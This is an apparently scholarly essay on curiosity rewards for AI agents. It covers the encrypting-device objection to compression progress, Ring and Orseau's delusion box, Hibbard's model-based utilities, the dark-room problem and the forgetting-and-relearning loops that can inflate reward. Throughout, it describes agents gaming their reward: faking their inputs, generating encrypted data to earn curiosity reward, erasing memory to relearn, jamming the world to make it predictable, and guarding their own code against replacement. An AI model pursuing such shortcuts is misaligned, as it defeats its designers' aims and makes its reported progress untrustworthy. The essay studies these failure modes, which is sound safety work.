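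This suggests that an agent could be rewarded for the structure it acquires instead of the bits it saves. The agent would then earn little reward from the device after the first round, because a new key doesn't help it understand anything else. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data, not as a reward, and their other results show that this fix would be incomplete. They argue that computation can create structure as well as apparent randomness. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules on a grid produce moving objects, and an observer without enough computing power to simulate every cell has to learn how those objects behave. An agent rewarded for structure might therefore still build puzzles for itself, but they would be more like new board games than encrypted files.

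In the recent version of Schmidhuber's theory, Herrmann and Schmidhuber call an object interesting in context if it makes the agent's existing record much shorter to describe. The revealed key fits this definition, since it is only 256 random bits but shortens the description of a million others. Oddly, their formal measure, the length of the shortest program that is fast enough, doesn't change when the key is revealed. The cipher with the right key written into it was a short, fast program all along, but the agent had no way to find it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think it reasonable to assume that a well-calibrated learner will stay close to the best available description, but encryption makes that assumption fail as badly as possible.

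### Moshe Looks's two caveats

Looks (2010) published the objection within months of the summit, in a two-page conference paper, *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. He credits the objection to Steve Rayhawk, who had made it privately in 2009. In Rayhawk's version, a pseudorandom generator turns an unknown seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, and the agent then looks up the seed. Looks observes that most people would find this kind of progress very uninteresting. He also thanks Schmidhuber for helpful discussion, so Schmidhuber probably knew about the objection by then.

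Looks then asks when the objection fails, which depends on how the agent scores a description. If only the length of a program matters, the agent can store the first few hundred bits of the stream with an instruction to try every key until one reproduces them. This description is short even though nobody could ever decompress it, so learning the key saves nothing.

The speed prior gives nearly the same result, because it charges a long computation only for the logarithm of its running time. Testing every n-bit key takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that is n + log₂ n. Storing the key costs n bits, so the reveal saves only about log₂ n. Applied to the 256-bit key, and leaving out the decoding program and other fixed costs, Looks's reasoning gives these rough figures:

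| How the agent counts the cost of the stream | Before the reveal | After the reveal | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only descriptions it can find and unpack | 1,000,000 | 256 | 999,744 |
| Program length, with running time free | 256 | 256 | 0 |
| Program length plus the logarithm of running time | 264 | 256 | 8 |

Looks doesn't think this rescues the principle, because Schmidhuber meant it for agents too limited to run such a search. An agent could adopt either of the last two rules for its bookkeeping, and would then credit itself with understanding streams that it can't predict at all.

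Rayhawk's version has a weakness that Yudkowsky's avoids. If the sequence is 2ⁿ bits long, an agent with time to read all of it nearly has time to test all 2ⁿ seeds. A 20-bit seed, for example, gives a sequence of about a million bits, but there are also only about a million possible seeds, and an ordinary computer could soon try them all. The puzzle works only if the seed is too long to find by search and the sequence is short enough to read, as with a 256-bit seed and a million-bit sequence.

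Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, so that progress on pseudorandom sequences would count for nothing and progress on books or pictures of faces would count for something. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. However, someone must choose the weights, and a single general principle was supposed to make such choices unnecessary. If the weights depend on what the data turn out to contain, the agent could also exploit them by encrypting a library or a photo album instead of a row of ones.

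Looks presents this caveat as a problem for the theory of human interest, but it is less damaging there than it seems. A woman who learns the key can't carry out the cipher in her head, so the stream remains incompressible to her brain, even if her laptop could compress it. Schmidhuber's theory would also predict that she is bored. The objection is stronger against an AI, which could run the cipher as part of its compressor.

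The second caveat concerns the discount factor γ, which makes a reward r after a delay t worth rγᵗ now. This is exponential discounting, but Looks cites evidence that people and many animals discount hyperbolically, valuing the reward at close to r / (1 + t). The hyperbolic curve is steep at first and then flattens, so preferences change as a reward gets closer.

Suppose a reader can have a small insight worth 10 today or a larger one worth 18 tomorrow. Under the hyperbolic formula they are worth 10 and 9, so she takes the small one. If both are ten days further off, they are worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91 and 18/12 = 1.5, so she prefers the larger one, but she will switch to the small one when the day comes. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.5 also prefers the small insight today, but keeps that preference at any distance.

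Schmidhuber says that someone looking at a complex painting should move her attention around it in whatever order gives the most learnable compression. Looks replies that a hyperbolic discounter can't stick to such a plan, because she will keep choosing whatever rewards her immediately. He suggests that people most enjoy works that control the pace for them, even if a perfectly rational viewer could get more out of something else. A detective story that saves the murderer's name for the last chapter would be one example. Looks offers no experiment to support this claim, which is about people's tastes and gives no reason to think an AI would avoid the device.

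### How capable the agent has to be

Yudkowsky's objection is about the maximum of a goal, but the argument needs an agent with limited computing power. The agent must be clever enough to plan the scheme but too slow to break the cipher. An agent with unlimited computing power would have no use for the device, since it would work out the key for itself. The second condition is easy to meet, because trying every 256-bit key at 10²⁴ guesses per second would take more than 10⁴⁵ years.

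Planning the scheme is harder. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that the computation needed to find the best exploration policy grows exponentially with the number of steps the agent looks ahead. The device yields no reward until the agent has built it, run it and received the key, so a robot that considers only its next action wouldn't invent it. But an agent that already understands encryption doesn't need to invent anything. If it runs on an ordinary computer, it might discover the trick by decoding a file and finding this unusually rewarding.

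Tests on weaker agents would therefore give little evidence of what a stronger one would do. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an online encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky and others, warns that a goal's strange maximum may not show up while developers are still building the system. The robot with three toys couldn't have built a cipher machine, so its good behaviour is no evidence that a more capable agent wouldn't build one.

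The time and computation needed to run the device are unlikely to stop the agent either. Encryption takes little computation, and at Schmidhuber's estimate of 100,000 bits a second for human memory, a million-bit stream takes ten seconds to record. Discounting future rewards makes little difference, because an impatient agent can use shorter streams and ask for keys more often. With streams of only 10,000 bits, it would still save about 97% of the bits it records. A designer could limit how much time the agent spent on the device by giving curiosity a small weight compared with the task, or by capping the total curiosity reward, but the device would remain one of the easiest ways to earn whatever curiosity reward was available.

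Boredom would not keep the agent away from the device, even though after a few rounds the agent knows that the next message will be another million ones. Under compression progress, an activity becomes boring only when it stops saving bits, and every new key saves nearly a million more. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's rule of returning to whatever activity most recently brought a breakthrough would also send the agent back to the device.

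The argument is weaker against information-gain rewards. A perfect reasoner would earn at most 256 bits per key, and could earn nearly as much by shuffling a pack of cards. Compression progress, by contrast, gives a large reward because the agent's computing time is limited.

### A fault in the goal or in the agent

*Unforeseen maximum* uses the device to illustrate a more general mistake. Someone proposes a goal U for an AI and checks it against what she values, V. She thinks of options that score well on U, finds that they also score well on V, and concludes that U is a good goal. Schmidhuber's U was the gain in compression, and the best options he thought of were art and science. But a capable AI has more options than the person who wrote the goal. One of them is the encrypting device, which scores much higher on U and much lower on V. In Yudkowsky's other example, an AI told to produce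 smiles turns all the matter it can reach into tiny molecular smiley faces.

In his notes to the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that if a goal depends on only some features of the world, a system that optimises it will often push the remaining features to extremes. Compression progress depends on how many bits the agent saves, not on what those bits describe, so a million ones serve as well as a million observations of the planets.

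One reader of Yudkowsky's story replied in an online discussion that better compression of what we observe still seemed valuable for its own sake, though less so than some other things. To this reader, the device looked more like a failure of embedded agency, a term for the difficulties that arise because an agent is part of the world it acts on, than a flaw in the goal. An astronomer who can only look at the sky can't plant encrypted messages there, so for her, compression progress really would mean astronomy. On this view, the problem arises when the agent can create the data it is supposed to explain.

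The two faults are easier to separate if someone else has built the device and the agent, which can't build anything, can only choose between watching it and looking through a telescope. An agent rewarded for compression progress would still watch the device, because it would gain a million bits every ten seconds, more than it could gain from the stars. So the goal itself rewards watching the device more than astronomy. The reply is right that this would rarely matter to an agent that couldn't build things, since encrypted records followed by their keys don't occur in nature.

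Researchers also plan to build agents that produce their own data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe a self-improving system that alternates between creating new material and learning from it, with no human choosing what it studies. The system needs a measure of interest so that it doesn't keep producing noise or things it already knows. But encrypted material whose key arrives later would pass a test based on the bits actually saved, and it would do so in every round.

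Rewarding the agent only for data it did not help produce would rule out the device, but it would also rule out the physicist's experiment and the composer's new piece, both of which Schmidhuber wants curiosity to explain. To keep those and exclude the device, the reward would have to depend on what the data are about, as it does with Looks's weights.

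## The case that an ideal knowledge-seeker gains nothing by deceiving itself

The encrypting device works only on an agent that is too slow to break the cipher. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) instead considered agents with unlimited computing power and direct control over their own senses. They compared agents that seek reward, a goal, correct predictions or knowledge, and argued that only the knowledge-seeker would not come to rely on faked inputs.

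All four are variants of AIXI, an idealised agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its environment. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations. The agent gives every program a prior probability, higher for shorter programs, and discards any program whose output disagrees with what it has observed. It then considers every possible future and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could run this procedure, but Ring and Orseau use it because such an agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, so any self-deception must come from its goal rather than from poor planning.

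### The delusion box

The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The box runs that program on whatever the world sends back, and the agent observes only the result. At first the program passes everything through unchanged. A robot that could hang a photograph in front of its own camera would have a crude delusion box.

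The agent doesn't know at first that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to consider this likely, and write P(DB) for the probability it assigns to the box's existence.

The reward-seeker receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let r̄ be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Then, per step,

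value of using the box ≥ P(DB) × 1

value of not using it ≤ P(DB) × r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) × 1 = 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄)

The second line is generous to honesty, because it assumes that the agent would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box. Even so, using the box is better once P(DB) > 1 − P(DB) × (1 − r̄). Collecting the P(DB) terms on one side gives P(DB) × (2 − r̄) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄)

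With r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds. An agent that is 70% sure of the box expects at least 0.70 from using it and at most 0.65 from not using it. At 60% the figures are 0.60 and 0.70, so the agent might still do better with the box, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it. The threshold is therefore the latest point at which the agent will switch. For an agent that already earns 0.9 without the box, it is about 91%. Ring and Orseau add that Schmidhuber's self-rewriting Gödel machine would use the box too.

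The goal-seeker gets a utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and this utility halves with every step the agent takes to get there. Suppose its goal is to see a finished tower, which takes six steps to build but only two to fake. Building the tower has a utility of 1/64 and faking it has an expected utility of P(DB) × 1/4, so the agent will fake it once P(DB) exceeds 1/16. This threshold is lower when faking takes fewer steps relative to building.

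The prediction-seeker gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. An ideal predictor makes about −log₂ ρ errors before it settles on a hypothesis with prior probability ρ, because each error rules out at least half of what it still thought possible. Suppose all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined prior of 1/1,024, while the full description of the actual world has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The agent makes about 10 errors before it is convinced that there is a box, and about 1,000 before it learns the world. It can therefore set the box to show the same picture forever, and never make another error, long before it understands the world.

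Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user, except that it can still reason and perceive, because it needs to overwrite only the reward part of each observation. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace the observations themselves, which blinds them.

### Why the knowledge-seeker looks past the box

The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many hypotheses as it can. If h is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of the programs that agree with it, then

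utility = −ρ(h)

The agent counts this utility only once, a fixed number of steps ahead, so how quickly it learns before then doesn't matter.

Imagine sixteen equally likely worlds, eight of which contain a delusion box. The agent programs the box to show a blue screen, and a blue screen appears. This rules out the eight worlds without a box and leaves ρ(h) at 1/2. In all eight remaining worlds, the screen stays blue while the program runs, so watching it longer rules out nothing more. If each look at the world outside the box halves the number of possibilities, four looks reduce the sixteen worlds to one and bring ρ(h) down to 1/16. A utility of −1/16 is better than −1/2, so the agent should turn off the blue screen and look at the world instead.

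The first blue screen was as informative as an unaltered observation, because the agent learned from it that the box existed. Ring and Orseau therefore claim only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box *consistently*. It might try the box as an experiment, but it has no reason to keep using it.

An observation that violates an agent's expectations rules out many hypotheses. The knowledge-seeker studies the world to make such observations, while the prediction-seeker avoids the world because they prove its predictions wrong. The knowledge-seeker would not gain by showing itself something complicated either, because it wrote the program in the box and, with unlimited computing power, already knows what the program will show.

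### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far, nothing could change the agent's code. Ring and Orseau next store that code inside the world, where both the agent and its surroundings can read and change it. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever the code has become. The agent can now die, meaning that something can replace its code with code that no longer pursues its goal.

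A survival agent, by comparison, has a utility of 1 as long as its code matches the original. In some worlds this agent stops exploring. If the environment once deleted the agent's code for a step after a certain action, the agent may never try that action again, so it would not notice if the action later became safe.

The reward-seeker turns into this survival agent in the case Ring and Orseau work out. They assume that the agent can change only by being replaced with a "simpleton" that does the same thing at every step and earns nothing. They also assume that the reward-seeker can keep observing the real world while the box feeds it a perfect reward. It then earns 1 at every step for as long as it exists, so its total reward depends only on how long it survives.

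The prediction-seeker needs information about the world to avoid threats, but new information brings prediction errors. Ring and Orseau call this its "cruel dilemma" and think the agent may well prefer the box. The goal-seeker might pursue its goal honestly, or it might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box.

The knowledge-seeker also has to protect its code, which makes it more cautious, but survival isn't enough for it. Ring and Orseau argue this using a simpler agent that earns a reward of 1 whenever an observation surprises it. The agent must stay intact to be surprised, but it earns nothing by staring at a blue screen, because that doesn't surprise it. It therefore has to keep looking for things it doesn't know.

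### Noise and the repair of 2013

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau developed this agent further as a fully autonomous learner that needs no teacher to give it rewards. He proved that, for a certain class of horizons, it eventually chooses as well as its goal allows. But in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he described a serious weakness of the agent, which works only in deterministic worlds, where the same actions always lead to the same observations. In other worlds, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau conceded that one could well consider this self-delusion.

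The weakness arises when every hypothesis is a program that fixes all observations in advance, because the agent then cannot represent chance. When it tosses a coin, half of the remaining programs predict heads and half predict tails. Either result rules out half of them, so the toss appears to reveal something about the world. The agent can repeat this by tossing the coin again.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, let the hypotheses contain chance and changed what the agent seeks. One hypothesis can now be that the coin lands heads half the time, and the agent's utility is the information gain about which hypothesis is true. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey, gives a formula for how much an agent should expect to gain:

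expected information gain = Σ w(ν) × KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here w(ν) is the agent's belief in hypothesis ν, and ξ is its overall forecast, the belief-weighted average of its hypotheses' forecasts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of difference between probabilities introduced earlier. The agent therefore expects to learn most where its hypotheses' forecasts differ.

Suppose the agent can toss either of two coins. It knows the first coin is fair. It thinks the second is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads, so it expects heads from that coin with probability 0.75. The divergence from that forecast is 0.21 bits if the second coin is fair and 0.42 bits if it has two heads, for an average of 0.31 bits.

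| | Coin known to be fair | Coin that is fair or two-headed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the next toss, in bits | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0 | 0.31 |

An agent that seeks entropy, meaning the most unpredictable observations, prefers the coin it already knows is fair. It expects 100 bits from 100 tosses and never has a reason to stop. The 2013 agent earns nothing from that coin, because all its hypotheses assign the same probabilities to the outcomes, so it tosses the other coin. A single tail shows that the second coin is fair, and a long run of heads makes it nearly certain that it isn't. The expected total gain can't exceed the one bit of uncertainty the agent started with, because the rewards telescope to a sum that depends only on the first and last belief states.

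This argument also covers a delusion box with dice inside. The entropy-seeker would use the box to produce endless surprises, while the information-seeker would at most study the dice until it knew how they behaved, and then look elsewhere.

Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, and that it avoids traps it could never escape, because a trapped agent has few experiments left to try. They define the agent for any countable set of hypotheses, including the set of all worlds involving chance that a computer could simulate, and they report toy experiments in which it behaved as expected.

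### How far the argument reaches

Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments" rather than theorems and proofs, although they give proofs where they can. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that their arguments for the reward-, goal- and prediction-seekers are not complete proofs.

The claim about the knowledge-seeker is also limited to an optimal version of the agent. This version already knows the true world when it plans, although its utility still depends on how many hypotheses a learner would have ruled out. It can therefore see that a learner would learn nothing more from the box. A learning agent would have to find that out, and Ring and Orseau say only that they expect it to eventually behave the same way.

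The delusion box also covers only one of the four routes of self-manipulation described earlier, altering the agent's inputs. The agent can't change its prior, forget part of its history or miscalculate ρ(h). When Ring and Orseau put the agent's code inside the world, they ask whether something will destroy the agent, not whether it could inflate its utility by tampering with its own beliefs.

The argument also depends on the agent having unlimited computing power. A limited agent could set the box to print the result of a long calculation that it had not done itself, and the output would surprise it even though it had written the program. Yudkowsky's encrypting device exploits the same limit, so his argument and this one are about different agents and can both be right. Any real agent will have limited computing power, as Yudkowsky's argument requires.

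Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best kind of agent to base an artificial general intelligence on. That is a much larger claim than that such an agent gains nothing by deceiving itself. An agent that doesn't deceive itself may still be dangerous to others, and nothing in the utility −ρ(h) would stop it from taking apart something valuable to see how it worked.

### Hibbard's model-based utility functions

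Hibbard mainly objects that the knowledge-seeker's utility function is too specialised. People will want machines that do other things, and those machines should not deceive themselves either. He uses his own dogs as an example. They are out of sight, and because he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares whether they are happy, not whether he observes happy dogs, so he would avoid delusions that stopped him from knowing how they were. He can still watch a film without getting confused, because it updates his picture of a make-believe world and not of the real one.

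He therefore proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates its utility from the state of the world in that model. Since the designer can't know in advance what the model will look like, she writes a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and the agent has to find the part of its model that fits. Before that, the agent spends a training period with a different utility function that makes it explore and learn.

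In one of Hibbard's two examples, the agent watches a switch that takes a random position every four steps and holds it in between. The agent can see the position and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next one. It can also override its display, which serves as the delusion box. If it never overrides the display, it knows the next position on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it earns (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875 per step on average. If it always overrides the display, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5.

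The agent therefore has a reason to keep watching. If its utility had depended on whether its guess matched the display, it could have made the display match every guess and earned a utility of 1. In Hibbard's other example, the agent earns utility for guessing a variable it never sees and must infer from two others. The variables follow a regular cycle, but each step has a 1% chance of an irregularity, so an agent that stopped watching would gradually lose track of where the variables were in the cycle.

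Both examples need some randomness. Hibbard points out that in a fully predictable world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so it loses this reason to avoid the box. His method also fails if the designer's description doesn't match anything in the learned model. He has shown that the method works in only two examples.

He proves that an agent would not change its utility function to one that made delusion attractive, because it would judge the change by its current one. The proof assumes that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement, that its discounting stays constant, and that nothing in the world can read or write its program.

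The agent in these examples also can't affect the switch. If it could jam the switch in one position, it would earn 1 at every step while observing the world without error. Basing utility on the world removes the agent's reason to deceive itself, but an agent rewarded for correct guesses then has a reason to make the world easier to guess.

### The dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed that living things act to keep their long-run surprise low, an idea he calls the free-energy principle. The obvious objection, known as the dark-room problem, is that a creature that wanted to avoid surprise could find a dark, silent room and stay there. This resembles Ring and Orseau's argument about the prediction-seeker, with a real room in place of the delusion box.

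In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), Friston, Thornton and Clark argued that surprise depends on what a creature expects, and that most creatures don't expect to live in the dark. Suppose an animal's model assigns a probability of 1/1,024 to a day without food, as it would have in the dark room, and about 1/8 to each of eight ordinary kinds of day outdoors. A day in the dark room carries 10 bits of surprise and a day outdoors about 3, so the animal should go out to minimize surprise.

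This works only if the animal's expectations persist despite contrary experience. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker updates its forecasts, so after enough days in the room it would expect to be there and would predict each new day correctly. If an animal never stops "expecting" food, however long it has gone without, that expectation functions as a desire.

Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*. They argue that a creature could "hack" the goal of minimising prediction error by moving somewhere predictable, and that this is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain the whole mind by that goal. If a theorist can credit people with whatever expectations fit their behaviour, the theory can accommodate almost any behaviour.

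Two groups replied in the same year. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defended the idea that organisms expect good outcomes and act to make those expectations true. This idea is hard to reconcile with ordinary pessimism. A patient can be sure that her test results will be bad and still want them to be good, so her expectation and her desire must differ.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge, Buckley and Tschantz answered that a creature that plans to reduce its *future* surprise has a reason to explore now. In active inference, the theory of action that grew out of Friston's principle, the value of a plan includes the information the creature expects to gain from it. A dark room offers little information once the creature knows what is in it. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes both active inference and the 2013 knowledge-seeker in one formal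 framework, in which the knowledge-seeker maximises the information it gains about its environment.

According to this reply, the creature leaves the dark room because it has some of the knowledge-seeker's motivation. This explanation works only while there is something left to learn. Once the creature understands its surroundings, it gains no information inside or outside the room, and only its preferences can keep it out.

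A reward for correct predictions can also encourage honest inquiry if the designer chooses what the agent has to predict. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Reward* (2020) considers an agent that earns reward for correctly guessing an unknown, such as which suspect committed a crime. If the agent guesses the likeliest suspect, its expected reward is the probability it gives to that suspect. The paper compares this probability with the negative entropy of the agent's beliefs, which is highest when the agent is certain. Apart from a constant offset, the two differ by at most log(e + n − 1) − 1, where n is the number of possible answers. With four suspects and natural logarithms, that is about 0.74. Rewarding good guesses is therefore a reasonable substitute for rewarding information, provided that the agent can't change the answer, as it can't change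 who committed the crime. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeker doesn't meet this condition, because it has to predict its next observation, which it can choose for itself.

### Gaining accuracy by changing the truth

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined beliefs that affect their own truth. In one of her cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his degree of confidence that he will succeed.

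Suppose accuracy means having a small squared error, the square of the difference between a person's degree of belief and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob's expected error is then

x(1 − x)² + (1 − x)x² = x(1 − x)

At x = 0.5 the error is 0.25. It is zero at both x = 1 and x = 0, because Bob is sure that he will succeed and does, or is sure that he will fall and does. If accuracy is all that matters, both of these beliefs are perfect. Bob wouldn't be deceiving himself in either case, since his belief would be true.

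Greaves's case of the imps is more troubling. Emily sees a child playing on the grass in front of her. More children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the others will come out with probability ½. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all the others will come out.

Suppose there are ten children in the summerhouse. If Emily believes what she sees, she makes no error about the child in front of her, but her best option for each of the other ten is a belief of ½, which has a squared error of 0.25. Her total error is 2.5. If she denies that the child in front of her is there, her squared error for that belief is 1, but she can be certain and correct about the other ten, so her total is 1. With more than four children in the summerhouse, believing the falsehood makes her beliefs more accurate overall.

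Most people would say Emily should believe that the child she can see is there. Greaves found that a version of causal decision theory, which judges a choice by what it brings about, handles most of her cases well. But no theory she considered seemed able to match people's intuitions in cases like Emily's. She takes this as evidence that the rational belief is not simply whichever belief leads to the most accuracy.

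An ideal knowledge-seeker can't accept the imps' bargain, because its beliefs follow from its observations by Bayes' rule and it can't choose to believe something else. It can still choose its actions, so if it were rewarded for being certain where the children would be in a minute, it could lock the summerhouse door. But the 2013 agent is rewarded for learning how its environment behaves, so once it knows how doors and children behave, it gains nothing by locking the children in.

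## Whether the reward pays for knowledge held or for each change of belief

The 2013 knowledge-seeker can't expect to earn more than one bit from tossing the coin that may have two heads, however many times it does so. A small change to the formula would remove this limit. Suppose a hiker receives a euro for every metre she climbs and pays one back for every metre she descends. Her earnings depend only on how much higher she finishes than she started. If she didn't have to pay for descents, she could earn as much as she liked by walking up and down the same hill. A curiosity reward can work either way, with knowledge in place of height.

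### Sums in which the middle cancels

Write H₀ for the agent's uncertainty at the start, in bits, H₁ for its uncertainty after one observation, and so on. If the reward for each step is the fall in uncertainty, the total over n steps is

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ) = H₀ − Hₙ

Every term between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. For example, a detective with four equally likely suspects starts with two bits of uncertainty. She earns two bits in total whether she clears two suspects with an alibi and a third with a fingerprint, or finds a film of the crime.

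*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) connects this to an older theory of reward design, in which the designer picks a potential, a number for how desirable a situation is, and rewards the agent for changes in it. The paper lets the potential depend on everything the agent has observed, so it can measure knowledge as well as position. If there is no discounting, a reward for reducing uncertainty about how the environment behaves is of this kind, with the agent's certainty as the potential.

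The information-gain formula given earlier differs slightly because it measures how far a belief moved and can never be negative. Suppose the detective is 90% sure that the butler is guilty and assigns the other 10% to the gardener, so her uncertainty is 0.47 bits. She asks a witness whether the butler was out that night. If the gardener did it, the witness will certainly say yes. If the butler did it, the witness will say yes one time in nine.

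| The witness's answer | Probability | Fall in uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, which leaves even odds | 0.2 | −0.53 | 0.74 |
| No, which proves the butler guilty | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.27 |

A "yes" makes the detective less certain, so the fall in uncertainty is negative, but she has learned something, so the information gain is positive. Averaged over the possible answers, the two measures are equal. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) gives the general result, which holds for any learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule. Over a series of updates, such a learner's total information gain equals its overall fall in uncertainty on average, though the two can differ on any one occasion.

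### Learning one bit ten times

Suppose an agent can erase its own memory. It thinks a switch inside a box is equally likely to be up or down. It gains one bit by looking, then loses the bit by erasing the memory. If it looks ten times and erases the memory between looks, it learns the bit ten times and loses it nine times.

The designer could score this in several ways. Signed progress counts a gain as +1 and a loss as −1. Clipped progress counts a gain as +1 and a loss as 0. Absolute progress counts both as +1. The last column applies a discount factor of 0.9 to each step after the first.

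| Scoring rule | Learning the bit once and keeping it | The loop | The loop, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0.60 |
| Clipped at zero | 1 | 10 | 4.62 |
| Absolute | 1 | 10 + 9 = 19 | 8.65 |

Without discounting, the signed rule makes the agent indifferent between the loop and remembering. With discounting, the agent prefers to remember, because it would lose 1 now by erasing a bit it knows and get back only γ by relearning it one step later. The hyperbolic discounter that Looks described would lose even more from the loop, since it would value the relearning at only ½.

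An identity that Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use for another purpose shows that no cleverer schedule of erasing would help. Let K₀ be the agent's knowledge at the start and K₁, K₂ and so on its knowledge after each step. Rearranging the discounted sum of signed gains gives

total = (1 − γ) × (K₁ + γK₂ + γ²K₃ + …) − K₀

The agent therefore earns the most reward by reaching the highest level of knowledge as early as possible and staying there. Any time it spends in self-inflicted ignorance lowers one of the K terms.

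This protection depends on penalizing the agent for every loss of knowledge. If the agent forgets when the reward isn't being calculated, the signed rule becomes the clipped one. Some designers arrange this on purpose. *Deep Curiosity Search* (2018) rewards a game-playing agent for visiting new places on a grid, and wipes the grid at the start of each game so that every place can earn a reward again. This encourages the agent to explore widely in every game, and the agent can trigger the wipe only by losing all its lives.

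The information-gain formula also doesn't penalize the agent for losing knowledge. If the agent is 99% sure of the switch and resets itself to 50%, the formula gives 2.33 bits for the reset and 0.92 bits for getting back to 99%. Forgetting earns more than relearning because the formula counts the reset as a discovery that a possibility the agent had almost ruled out is quite likely. The formula is safe for an agent whose beliefs change only through honest updating, but for any other agent the designer would have to reward the fall in uncertainty itself. A cap on the total reward would limit how many rounds of forgetting and relearning are rewarded, but wouldn't make the early rounds less attractive.

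### Why compression progress does not cancel

Charging for losses isn't enough to make compression progress telescope. Each reward compares two models on the agent's whole record, and as Viteri and colleagues point out, the record grows between one reward and the next. Two successive rewards are

L(model 0, history 1) − L(model 1, history 1)

L(model 1, history 2) − L(model 2, history 2)

The two terms with model 1 would cancel if they described the same history. Because history 2 is longer, they leave behind the number of bits that the new data took up when they arrived. Adding up all the steps gives

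total compression progress = bits the data took on arrival − bits the record takes at the end

The learnable pattern from the three screens fits this. Its tiles took 80, 40, 20 and 10 bits to store when they arrived in the four sessions. By the end, the agent could store all of them in zero bits, not counting the bits needed for the rule itself. The saving is therefore 150 bits, which equals the sum of the four rewards in the earlier table.

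An agent can increase this total by making data take many bits to encode on arrival and fewer later, as Yudkowsky's encrypting device does, or by forgetting. Suppose the agent knows the rule and has one session of the pattern on record. If it erases the rule, the record grows from 0 to 80 bits, and the agent loses 80 bits of reward. It then watches another session, which adds 80 bits to the record. When it relearns the rule, the record shrinks from 160 bits to 0, and the agent earns 160. The agent gains 80 bits overall from a session that would have earned it nothing if it had kept the rule.

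In the next round, the agent loses 160 for erasing and gains 240 for relearning, so it again comes out 80 ahead. Here discounting eventually stops the loop, because the penalty comes before the reward and both grow with the record. If the reward for relearning is discounted by a factor of 0.9 relative to the penalty for erasing, the first eight rounds yield a net gain and the ninth yields zero.

Viteri and colleagues describe a different failure, which doesn't require forgetting. In their example, a machine has two buttons. One reveals an unknown one-bit fact about the machine, and the other tosses a coin. Whichever button the agent presses first, every later observation repeats that result. Both buttons produce records of the same form, so a compressor without information about which button is which can't distinguish the fact from a coin toss. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any such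 compressor, under one of the two possible wirings, an agent can earn the maximum compression progress and never learn the fact. They leave open what happens if the compressor is given the set of possible worlds in advance.

### Agents that forget without trying

An ideal Bayesian could not run the forgetting loop, because Bayes' rule never makes it discard evidence. The loop needs an agent that can act on its own memory or one that forgets by itself. Neural networks can forget by themselves because training on new material can overwrite what they learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

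Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) found in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* that forgetting can make familiar places rewarding again. They used random network distillation, in which one network learns to predict the output of a fixed network with random weights, and the agent's reward is the prediction error. The error should fall as an image becomes familiar. But in the Atari game *James Bond*, the reward for the opening screen kept rising during training, even though the agent saw it at the start of every game.

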